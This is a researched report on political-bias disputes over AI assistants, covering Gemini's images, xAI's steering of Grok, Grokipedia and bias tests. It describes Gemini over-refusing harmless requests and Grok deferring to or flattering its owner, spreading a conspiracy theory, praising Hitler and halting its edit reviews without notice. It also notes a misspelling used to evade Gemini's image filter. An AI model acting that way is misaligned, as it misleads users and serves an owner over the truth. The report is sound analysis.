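# US conservatives, Musk's xAI and the Trump administration on ideological bias in AI assistants

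## The complaint of ideological bias and the Gemini images of February 2024

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok use large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to generate replies to users. Many conservatives in the United States hold that the companies behind these products build them to give left-leaning answers. The complaint began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Washington Post report in the Anchorage Daily News (2024), and it echoed an older charge against social media platforms. It became a national dispute in February 2024, when Google's Gemini generated images of America's founders as Black, Asian and Native American men. Elon Musk's company xAI offers Grok as an alternative, and in July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on which models federal agencies may buy. Google, Meta and the Trump administration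 all say they want assistants free of ideological bias, meaning a tendency to favour one political side, but they disagree about what counts as neutral.

### Where a developer can change an answer

A developer can affect how an assistant answers a question, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, at several stages. The first is the choice of training data. A model that has learned from many editorials in favour of a raise and few trade newsletters against one will tend to repeat the editorials' framing. In post-training, the developer rewards the kinds of answer it wants, and it might rate replies that set out both sides above replies that pick one. The developer also writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and the user usually doesn't see. If the prompt told the model not to take positions on contested policies,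 the model would describe the range of views instead of giving a verdict.

Software can also rewrite the user's request before the model receives it, for instance by adding "according to economists" to the question. If the assistant uses retrieval, looking up web pages or other documents while answering, a list of preferred sites can determine whether the reply draws on a trade union's study or a restaurant lobby's. Finally, a separate check called an output filter can replace a finished reply with a refusal, for example because the reply names a candidate in a current election.

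After bad publicity, companies tend to add rules at the level of the whole system, the Post reported, because such rules cost less than filtering billions of training examples or retraining the model. A user sees only the reply, and the same slanted sentence could come from any of these changes, which is why the argument over Gemini's images was so hard to settle.

### The images and the pause

Google added image generation to the Gemini app in early February 2024, using a separate image model, Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting odd results on X, which Musk owns. Debarghya Das, a computer scientist, wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Frank Fleming, a writer for the satirical site Babylon Bee, made a game of asking Gemini for an image of a Caucasian man and said he had not succeeded, according to the Washington Examiner's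 *Google apologizes for AI bot generating inaccurate images of 'diverse' historical figures*.

In one widely shared post, Gemini had responded to a request for a Founding Father's portrait with pictures of four men in colonial-era clothes. One was Black, one was Asian, one was a Native American wearing a headdress, and the fourth also had darker skin. The same account also showed a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as a pope. On 21 February another user asked for a "1943 German Solidier", deliberately misspelled to get past the filter that blocked Nazi images. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the pictures appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform.

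Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson amplified the posts. That Wednesday night Musk also posted a cartoon of two roads for AI, one marked "Maximum truth-seeking" beside xAI's logo and the other "Woke Racist" beside the logos of OpenAI and Gemini (Ars Technica, *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images*, 2024). The New York Post put one of the images on its front page, and House Republicans shared the paper's post with the caption "Joe Biden's America" (Platformer, *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*).

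Google first responded on 21 February, saying that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" for a product with users around the world, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next morning it paused Gemini's generation of all images of people.

It is unclear how often Gemini made such mistakes. Before the pause, a Post reporter tried six requests that named no race, including one for a teacher and one for an engineer, and Gemini produced images of white people. So the broadest complaint, that Gemini would not draw white people at all, was wrong. But Gemini did produce inaccurate historical images, as Google admitted.

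By then users were also sharing a text reply in which Gemini would not say whether Musk's posts or Adolf Hitler had done more harm. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, addressed both problems in a memo to staff on 27 February. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) printed the memo in full. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, but he gave no technical explanation.

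It also doesn't give a date for the feature's return, though MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reports that Pichai pledged a relaunch within weeks. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the return to 28 August, six months later. Google was moving Gemini to a newer image model, Imagen 3, and it restored pictures of people over the following days, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. The terms in Google's *New in Gemini* exclude photorealistic images of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors.

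### What caused the images

Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's fullest explanation the day after the pause, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see more than one ethnicity. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive. The tuning explains the images of the founders and the Vikings, and the excess caution explains at least some of the refusals. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group.

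Raghavan did not say where in the system the tuning acted, and users theorized that software, without showing them, added words such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to a request before the image model received it. Someone on X claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process. OpenAI had done much the same with its image generator DALL-E in July 2022. Ars Technica found the theory consistent with how such systems work, and Platformer reported it as fact. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, treated it as only one possibility. Another was that the system might generate ten images, sort them by skin tone and display the top four.

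Rewriting is a good guess, mainly because of the OpenAI precedent. Gemini's description of itself is weak evidence, since a language model can give a plausible but false account of how it works. Neither Raghavan's post nor Pichai's memo confirms the theory.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, says that an unnamed "major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images because it was "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". The order and Google's post agree that the company deliberately adjusted its product to show diversity and that false pictures followed. They differ over whether it meant to put accuracy second, as Trump claimed, or had failed to build in an exception, as Raghavan wrote.

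The public record fits Raghavan's version better. Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, conceded the historical errors before the pause and promised to fix them, which he would have been unlikely to do if the errors were policy. Albergotti likewise concluded that nobody at Google had set out to draw Black Vikings, and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong. If hidden rewriting was the cause, "trained" is the wrong word, because the change came after training. Still, if Google had cared a great deal about historical accuracy, it would presumably have tested a few historical prompts before launch.

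A second disagreement, over how to depict people in response to open-ended requests, has outlasted the bug. Krawczyk said Google would continue to show a range of people for such requests. But Trump's order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, which on a plain reading covers the dog walker as well as the founders. Leaving a model unadjusted does not make its images neutral either. When the Post asked Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, for a person receiving social services, it showed only non-white people, although 63 percent of food stamp recipients were white. Somebody therefore has to decide what people should look like when a prompt doesn't specify it.

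### The conservative case and the main reply

The strongest form of the conservative case is that a few companies now supply answers to a very large public, and if they hire people of similar outlook, those people will share blind spots. An error obvious to an outsider can then pass every review before launch, without any conspiracy at Google. Users cannot see the settings and cannot tell a considered answer from a steered one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared part of this worry, and responded to the Gemini affair by arguing that the public needs a variety of assistants for the same reasons it needs a variety of newspapers.

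Three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance (now the vice president), made the case more carefully than Musk in a letter to Pichai dated 3 June 2024, which Senator Lummis's office (2024) published. They asked whether Google had known about the outputs before release and, if so, why it released the product, or, if not, how its testing missed them. They also asked Google to commit to putting factual accuracy above ideological viewpoints in training. They objected that Google had made no public statement about Gemini's text responses, including a reported refusal to acknowledge that Hamas is a designated terrorist organisation.

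In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, took up the point about hidden settings. It proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026). As quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the commission argues that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim at the truth, so secret steering may deceive them. The draft also targets state law. The commission says a company could deceive its customers even by steering outputs to comply with Colorado's AI act, which can make developers liable for discriminatory outcomes. The FTC took comments until 31 July and did not say when or whether it would issue a final version.

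The call for disclosure is the most persuasive part of the complaint, because it does not depend on where the neutral point lies. Users who can read an assistant's settings can judge them. The claim about staff is weaker, because neither the senators' letter nor Trump's order contains evidence about the politics of the people who build assistants, and the problems at Gemini's launch could as easily have come from haste as from shared opinion.

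The main reply is that a lean can arise without any political aim. In an April 2025 blog post quoted in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, Meta wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, and blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. A model learns to write like its sources, so if most of the text on a subject leans one way, the default answer will too. Human ratings can add to the effect. In post-training, people often compare pairs of answers, and if they find one framing more polite or more careful, the developer ends up rewarding that framing across thousands of examples, even though no one asked for a political result.

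Meta has an obvious interest in blaming the internet, but it did concede the lean. Training on the same web data can also bias a model in other directions. Safiya Umoja Noble, who studies the internet at UCLA, told the Post that image generators had learned from large amounts of racist and sexist material.

The reply is a good answer to the charge of intent. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about control, because a company that knows its data lean and releases the model anyway has made a choice, just as a company that corrects for the lean has. It also fits the Gemini images poorly, because those errors came from something Google had added.

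### Pressure from a state and from private lawsuits

Some of the pressure on developers is unrelated to federal purchasing. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their chatbots' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey called this a straightforward historical question and suggested that the answers might break the state's consumer protection law. But such a ranking is a judgment that historical records cannot settle, unlike the question of what George Washington looked like. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that Bailey was in effect asking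 for more censorship while other Republicans were accusing technology companies of censoring too much. No result of the inquiry has come to light.

Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigns against corporate DEI programmes, has got further by suing AI companies. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, including that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and Starbuck became a consultant to Meta on political bias in its models. A second suit, against Google, is still open. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss it in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but did not rule on whether the allegations are true. Starbuck alleges a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree, based on a statement by Google's own chatbot. Google's lawyers replied that manipulative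 prompts had led the chatbot to say this. Adams left that dispute for the evidence stage. Starbuck could still win without prevailing on it, by showing that Google knew the chatbot's statements about Starbuck were false and let them continue.

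## How xAI steers Grok and produces Grokipedia

Musk built a new assistant, while Bailey and Starbuck have tried to change those of other companies. In an April 2023 interview with the television host Tucker Carlson, Musk complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct" and promised an alternative called TruthGPT, "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". xAI, which Musk founded that year, previewed the assistant in November as Grok. Musk has since called the goal a "maximally truth-seeking" AI.

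### What the promise leaves open

Musk contrasts seeking the truth with being "woke". In a reply to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he equated training an AI to be woke with training it to lie. The contrast fits some errors, such as Gemini's images of Black Vikings, which were false and which a developer that put accuracy first would not have released. But whether abortion should be legal is mostly a question of values, which facts alone can't settle. Even on factual questions, the goal of seeking the truth provides no rule for choosing between sources that disagree, and several of xAI's later changes to Grok were about which sources to trust.

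Truth-seeking also differs from neutrality, which Musk has promised as well. When Grok reached paying X subscribers in December 2023, it gave progressive answers on social justice, climate change and transgender identity. After a researcher's test placed Grok on the left, Musk promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". A developer interested only in truth would have asked whether the answers were wrong. If the evidence on a question supports one party's position, moving the answer toward the middle makes it less accurate.

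Part of Grok's early lean may have come from OpenAI's GPT models. Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had partly distilled Grok from them, meaning it trained Grok on their outputs. Distillation can pass on a model's habits along with its skills, so Grok may have picked up some of the tendencies Musk objected to.

One early correction to Grok was unrelated to Musk's complaints. In the summer of 2024, Grok falsely stated that the Democrats could not replace Joe Biden as their candidate because ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. This was an easy case because nobody defended the claim. Several secretaries of state, who oversee state elections, asked for a fix, and xAI made Grok direct people with election questions to the government site vote.gov.

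### The changes of 2025

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. When users asked which person in the United States Grok would execute if it could choose one, it named Musk or Trump, and xAI changed the system prompt in response. The same month, users found another line in the prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." This was an instruction about retrieval. If someone asked who spreads false claims online, Grok was supposed to set aside any article that named either man and build its reply from the rest.

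Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and xAI removed it. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. To xAI's credit, this openness let users catch the line. But if Babuschkin's account is true, one employee could change the product's answers in its owner's favour, and no reviewer noticed.

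In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. When Guardian journalists and other users asked why, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real and racially motivated. As with Gemini, Grok's answer alone would be weak evidence, but xAI confirmed that someone had interfered. It blamed an "unauthorized" change and promised to start publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The prompts described Grok as "extremely skeptical". Anthropic was one of the few other large AI companies that published their prompts at the time.

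In June a user complained that Grok's answers were too progressive, and Musk agreed that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The next change came in early July, when xAI added an instruction to be "politically incorrect" and Musk announced that users would notice a difference. The New York Times later compared Grok's replies from before and after the update. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok had previously replied that it could not say without more data, but after the update it blamed the left.

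Within days Grok was also praising Adolf Hitler on X, calling itself "MechaHitler" and criticising Jewish surnames. xAI removed the instruction, but the company blamed the episode on a prompt containing a different line, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Grok had therefore run for a time on instructions missing from the public repository, two months after xAI had promised to publish them. Willison called xAI's manual updates to the repository inadequate and urged the company to automate them.

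Neither line mentions Jews or Hitler. A few words about tone were apparently enough to make the model produce material it had learned in training. xAI could influence the direction of Grok's answers but couldn't predict how extreme they would be.

On 11 July xAI instructed Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and the Times found that Grok's answers moved further to the right. On 15 July the company restored the instruction to be "politically incorrect", perhaps because it had blamed something else.

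By then users had found a different problem in Grok 4, released on 9 July. When they asked for its opinion on abortion or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it often searched X for Musk's views before replying. In one case its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt to require that answers "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

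If xAI's explanation is right, nobody told Grok to consult Musk, and a reader of the published prompt would have found nothing wrong with it. An owner's views can therefore influence a chatbot's answers without anyone ordering it. Something similar may have happened around the release of Grok 4.1 in November 2025, when users found Grok praising Musk extravagantly and ranking him as "the world's top human".

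The prompt repository is still public, and xAI says it contains the prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. But the July 2025 wording on politics is a poor guide to Grok's current instructions, because xAI has since retired Grok 4 and had reached Grok 4.7 by September 2026. Prompts are also only one way to steer a model. If xAI rewarded a political preference in post-training, the repository would not show it.

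### How Grok writes an encyclopedia

xAI's second product carries the same aim into reference works. At a conference held by the All-In podcast in September 2025, Musk was describing how Grok took in Wikipedia and other sources when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, suggested publishing the result as "Grokipedia". Musk announced the project that month. As Fortune (2025) reported, Musk told the conference that Grok examines a source such as a Wikipedia page, works out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrites the page accordingly.

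Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 and crashed soon afterward. When it came back, a counter on the homepage showed more than 885,000 articles, according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils Grokipedia, an AI-Built Alternative to Wikipedia* quotes Musk as writing that even version 0.1 was better than Wikipedia.

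Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. A Cornell Tech study cited in the journalist Stephen Harrison's *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* found that 56 percent of entries carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. Michigan Public (2025) observed that the page on buttocks was virtually a copy of Wikipedia's without the pictures. Wikipedia's licence allows copying, even for profit, as long as the copier gives credit and shares the new version on the same terms. Four days after the launch, Musk said the copying was intentional. PolitiFact reported that the team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content.

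Grok wrote the other entries, apparently including the one on Joseph Stalin, which has no such notice. xAI's description of its prompt repository does not mention Grokipedia, so readers can see less of the company's instructions for it than for the assistant. But Jason Koebler of the technology site 404 Media found pages containing the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which look like a stray piece of the model's reasoning and suggest that xAI had told Grok not to cite Wikipedia.

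In *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became one of its best-known critics, traced several errors to bad sources that Grok had repeated. He argued that Grok lacked the judgment to question a source, especially when sources conflicted. He suggested that the software list uncertain points for people who know the subject to review, which would restore some of the human checking that xAI had removed.

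Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but registered users can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. Since version 0.2, released in November 2025, Grok has also made the approved changes, and it proposes changes of its own. The site had about 5.6 million articles by early 2026 and more than six million by August. English Wikipedia, which volunteers have been writing since 2001, has over seven million.

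Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia page directly, and anyone else can undo the change. Earlier versions stay available, and editors argue over changes on each article's public discussion page. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the misinformation researcher Renée DiResta concedes that this is slow and sometimes messy. Grokipedia can settle a dispute in minutes, but a reader who loses has no other editor to appeal to. The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok* describes the difference as one of power, with Musk setting the terms on Grokipedia and contributors deciding collectively on Wikipedia.

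### Musk's case against Wikipedia

Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and has urged supporters not to donate to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it. His quarrel with Wikipedia is partly personal. In January 2025 he attacked its description of a gesture he had made at a Trump inauguration event. Many viewers thought the gesture resembled a Nazi salute.

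The more serious argument is about sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list that grades news outlets by reliability, and Sanger complained on Carlson's show that it shuts out conservative outlets such as Fox News. Musk announced Grokipedia after that complaint, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk announces ‘Grokipedia’ as Wikipedia alternative from xAI*. If editors aren't allowed to cite an outlet, its reporting will rarely shape an article, however fairly they write. This also affects AI assistants, which are trained on Wikipedia and look it up while answering.

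Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars* (2026) also criticizes Wikipedia's market power, calling the site a "knowledge monopoly" that is not ready for Grokipedia. Earlier challengers, including Conservapedia and Sanger's own Citizendium, never came close to Wikipedia's size. Grokipedia has come close because a language model can write millions of pages cheaply. But Grokipedia began by copying more than half of its entries from Wikipedia, so it doesn't offer readers much of a second opinion on those subjects.

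Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, called Musk's claims about the site "factually incorrect" and predicted that a language model would fill Grokipedia with "massive errors". The Wikimedia Foundation replied that people create Wikipedia's knowledge, that AI companies rely on it, and that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist". The entries Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia do depend on it, but the reply does not rebut the charge of bias, since people can be biased too.

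EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, defends the source list kept by Wikipedia's editors. It says the editors treat certain right-wing outlets as unreliable but regularly cite right-wing publications that check their facts, and judge left-wing newspapers by the same standard. Whether they apply that standard evenly is open to dispute, but critics can read the list and challenge it. Grokipedia's standard is looser. DiResta noted on a Lawfare podcast that it cites InfoWars, a conspiracy site that Wikipedia's editors would reject. Grokipedia also depends on a judgment about which sources are reliable, but xAI makes that judgment in private.

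### The edit record and the halt of April 2026

The best evidence of how xAI maintains Grokipedia comes from *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggested edits had waited more than six weeks for a decision. Early on, half of all suggestions received a decision within about three minutes, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research group at Columbia University.

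To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, DiResta and Robertson submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Other readers had already made identical requests, some of which had been waiting since the day after the 12 June offering.

DiResta and Robertson then reconstructed the record on a large scale. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its most popular pages, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles that contain a given word. They searched for the 10,000 most common title words and collected more than 300,000 pages. They found 225,496 suggested edits across 34,519 of those pages.

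Two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8 percent of the suggestions. Grok also decides whether to accept suggestions, so xAI's software was reviewing its own proposals most of the time. The method favours popular pages, and the share could be different among the millions of rarely visited ones. Thirteen people had made 42.6 percent of the human contributions.

Grok stopped deciding on suggested edits to Grokipedia after 24 April 2026. On the ChatGPT article, it approved 12 suggestions made that day and none made later. DiResta and Robertson found the same pattern on the largest political pages of both parties and on the page of a second-division football club, which makes political caution an unlikely cause. In all, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting a decision. DiResta and Robertson also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date to check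 whether Grok was still changing articles out of sight, and found no changes to the text of any page.

Spam doesn't explain the halt either. Requests labelled as factual updates made up 97 percent of all requests, and Grok had accepted 76.5 percent of them before the freeze. The label doesn't prove that the corrections were right, but the system had been handling such requests without trouble. The automated accounts had also stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before readers' requests began to pile up. That looks like a decision inside xAI, although DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether the company was preparing a major revision or had given up on the project.

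They also found that many edits the Tow Center had recorded as accepted, in data it saved from October 2025 to January 2026, now appeared in the log as rejected. This was probably caused by a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Each suggestion is tied to a highlighted passage, and when the rewrite altered that passage, the log marked the suggestion as rejected with the message "Highlighted section not found". Nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now carried that label, even though their content seemed to be in the text. This was probably a bug rather than concealment, but the log was the main public evidence of how Grok edits, and anyone who relied on it would have counted accepted changes as rejections. xAI's public feed of live edits had also disappeared some time between mid-January and early March.

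The freeze affected more than the site's own readers, because other companies' AI systems cite Grokipedia. An analysis published in March 2026 by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. When these systems retrieve an article, xAI's choices about it can reach people who have never used an xAI product. The site's direct audience is harder to judge, because its own counter showed over 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama, while the traffic firm Similarweb estimated only 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026. Automated traffic may account for much of the difference.

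Grokipedia began processing edits again in late September 2026, and xAI released version 0.3 on 30 September. The new version has a redesigned page of live edits that shows a larger number of recent changes at once, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). The pseudonymous blogger Camestros Felapton found in *Slopopedia lurches back* (2026) that Andy Burnham's page now described him as Britain's prime minister and no longer as mayor of Greater Manchester, but that less prominent pages still had many errors. In November Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found two Grokipedia entries about himself, one of which credited him with the career of a baseball coach of the same name.

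## What tests of assistants and of Grokipedia have found

xAI's published prompts show what the company asked of Grok, but not how Grok then answered. To find that out, researchers and journalists have put identical questions to several models and scored the replies. Two such tests in 2026 placed Grok on opposite sides. In June the Washington Post found that Grok gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. In October a research studio called Convovo found that when Grok named a major-party candidate for the midterm elections, it almost always named the Republican.

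### The Washington Post's policy questions

For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions. Researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University had written the questions to resemble what people might ask an assistant. One was about Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. The Post sent the questions through each model's API, the interface programmers use to reach a model directly, which often has fewer restrictions than the consumer app. A short system prompt limited each reply to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level.

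A reporter read the replies and marked whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the Post also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the extra replies. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases, and the balance of left and right arguments stayed about the same.

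OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the model as GPT-5.5. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. The Chinese company DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning replies than any other model, but it still gave more wholly left-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

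Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more space for context. That is a fair point, but Gemini fitted both sides into the same 30-word limit. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had allowed longer answers in their own study and also found the lean. They put 30 questions to 24 models and asked 10,000 Americans whether the answers seemed slanted, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, one of the researchers reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing lean in almost all the models. Respondents rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

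OpenAI and Google both told the Post they could not reproduce its findings. The Post has published its code, so others can try. The test's weakest point is probably that one reporter decided which arguments count as left or right. The Dartmouth and Stanford study reduced this problem by asking the public.

### A forced choice between candidates

Convovo, led by the Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked two AI models whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress or governor. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, gives the prompt: "Who should I vote for in the [race]? Name one candidate." A further line told the models not to hedge. On 21 October, Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol about each race three times through their APIs, with web search switched on. The prompt named the race but not the candidates,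 so the models had to look up who was running.

Excluding refusals and minor candidates, Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of answers and GPT the Democrat in 97 percent. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went back to Convovo's public data and counted 1,437 answers from each model. Grok refused 375 times and picked the Republican 952 times, about two-thirds of all its answers. GPT refused 313 times and picked the Democrat 1,082 times, about three-quarters. The gap is still very wide, and the two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

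A district's political leaning often did not determine which candidate the models recommended. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Parikh found one exception for Grok, which was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy such as sexual harassment claims.

A forced choice shows the direction of a lean but not its strength. A model with a slight preference for one party's platform could name that party's candidate in nearly every race, because the same preference would decide each race. The 97 percent figure is therefore good evidence that GPT's lean is consistent but poor evidence that it is extreme.

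The two models also retrieved different pages. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 percent of Grok's answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent and X in 41 percent, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia and on the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, which have content deals with OpenAI. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes looked up the Democrat but not the Republican.

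At TechCrunch's request, Parikh then ran 30 races without web search, this time telling the models the candidates' names. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked the Democrat in three. 林 reports that in a run of all 479 races without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43.

Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", the numbers that a model learns in training, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. The evidence is strong for GPT but less clear for Grok, because these runs removed search and added the candidates' names at the same time. Grok may have refused because it had no current information, or because a prompt that spelled out the choice triggered a rule against endorsements. A refusal also doesn't show which way the model would have leaned. Parikh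 also suspects that both models searched for reasons to justify a lean they already had. If that is true of Grok, its lean partly determined which pages it found.

When Convovo put the same question to the consumer apps, both refused to answer. OpenAI replied that using the API with a prompt demanding a recommendation doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which it says is "objective by default". Evidence from real accounts supports the first of these claims. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

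But an assistant that refuses to endorse anyone can still lean in the rest of its answer. Parikh later used simple prompts to get recommendations from both apps, and these recommendations largely matched the API results. The Princeton team found that when ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was switched on, its answers moved toward the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, mainly through what they emphasised. The shift is small, the data are preliminary, and two AI models did the scoring. The shift also means that Democrats and Republicans can get slightly different answers from the same product, which a test through the API would miss.

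### Why Grok leaned left in one test and right in the other

The Post's and Convovo's results for Grok may have diverged because they asked different kinds of questions. The Post asked about policies and counted arguments, while Convovo asked about people and counted names. A model might repeat the most common arguments for a wealth tax and still recommend a Republican after reading a voter guide that favours one. The difference between app and API cannot by itself explain the divergence, because both used the API.

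The most important difference between the two tests is probably web search. Convovo switched it on, whereas Schaul does not mention it in describing the Post's method. If Grok answered the Post from its training alone, it would have drawn on much the same internet text as its competitors, and possibly on habits that xAI copied from OpenAI's models through distillation. With search on, conservative sites could pull its answers to the right. But Grok's sources are not always conservative. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models looked up when asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times. What Grok retrieves seems to depend a good deal on how someone asks.

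The version of the model may also have changed between June and October. Earlier results suggest that Grok has moved. On election day in November 2025, PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* passed on screenshots in which Grok recommended a straight Democratic ticket in Virginia. These are anecdotes from a partisan outlet, but they fit the public's ratings from that summer. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings gave political quizzes to seven assistants and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Not every result fits a steady move to the right, though. In May 2026, a month before the Post's test, the company Forum AI found that Grok's biased answers to news questions mostly favoured the right.

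Each of Convovo's requests to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions", and Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) suggests that they point to something more than a faulty setting. They might contain political guidance, or only instructions for using the model's search tool. xAI did not respond to TechCrunch in time for its story.

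A better experiment would ask one version of Grok both sets of questions, with the same wording, once with search on and once with it off. It would then give Grok the pages GPT had retrieved, and give GPT the pages Grok had retrieved. If the recommendations followed the pages, retrieval would be the cause. Neither the Post nor Convovo swapped the pages, so retrieval is still only the best guess.

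### Grokipedia against Wikipedia

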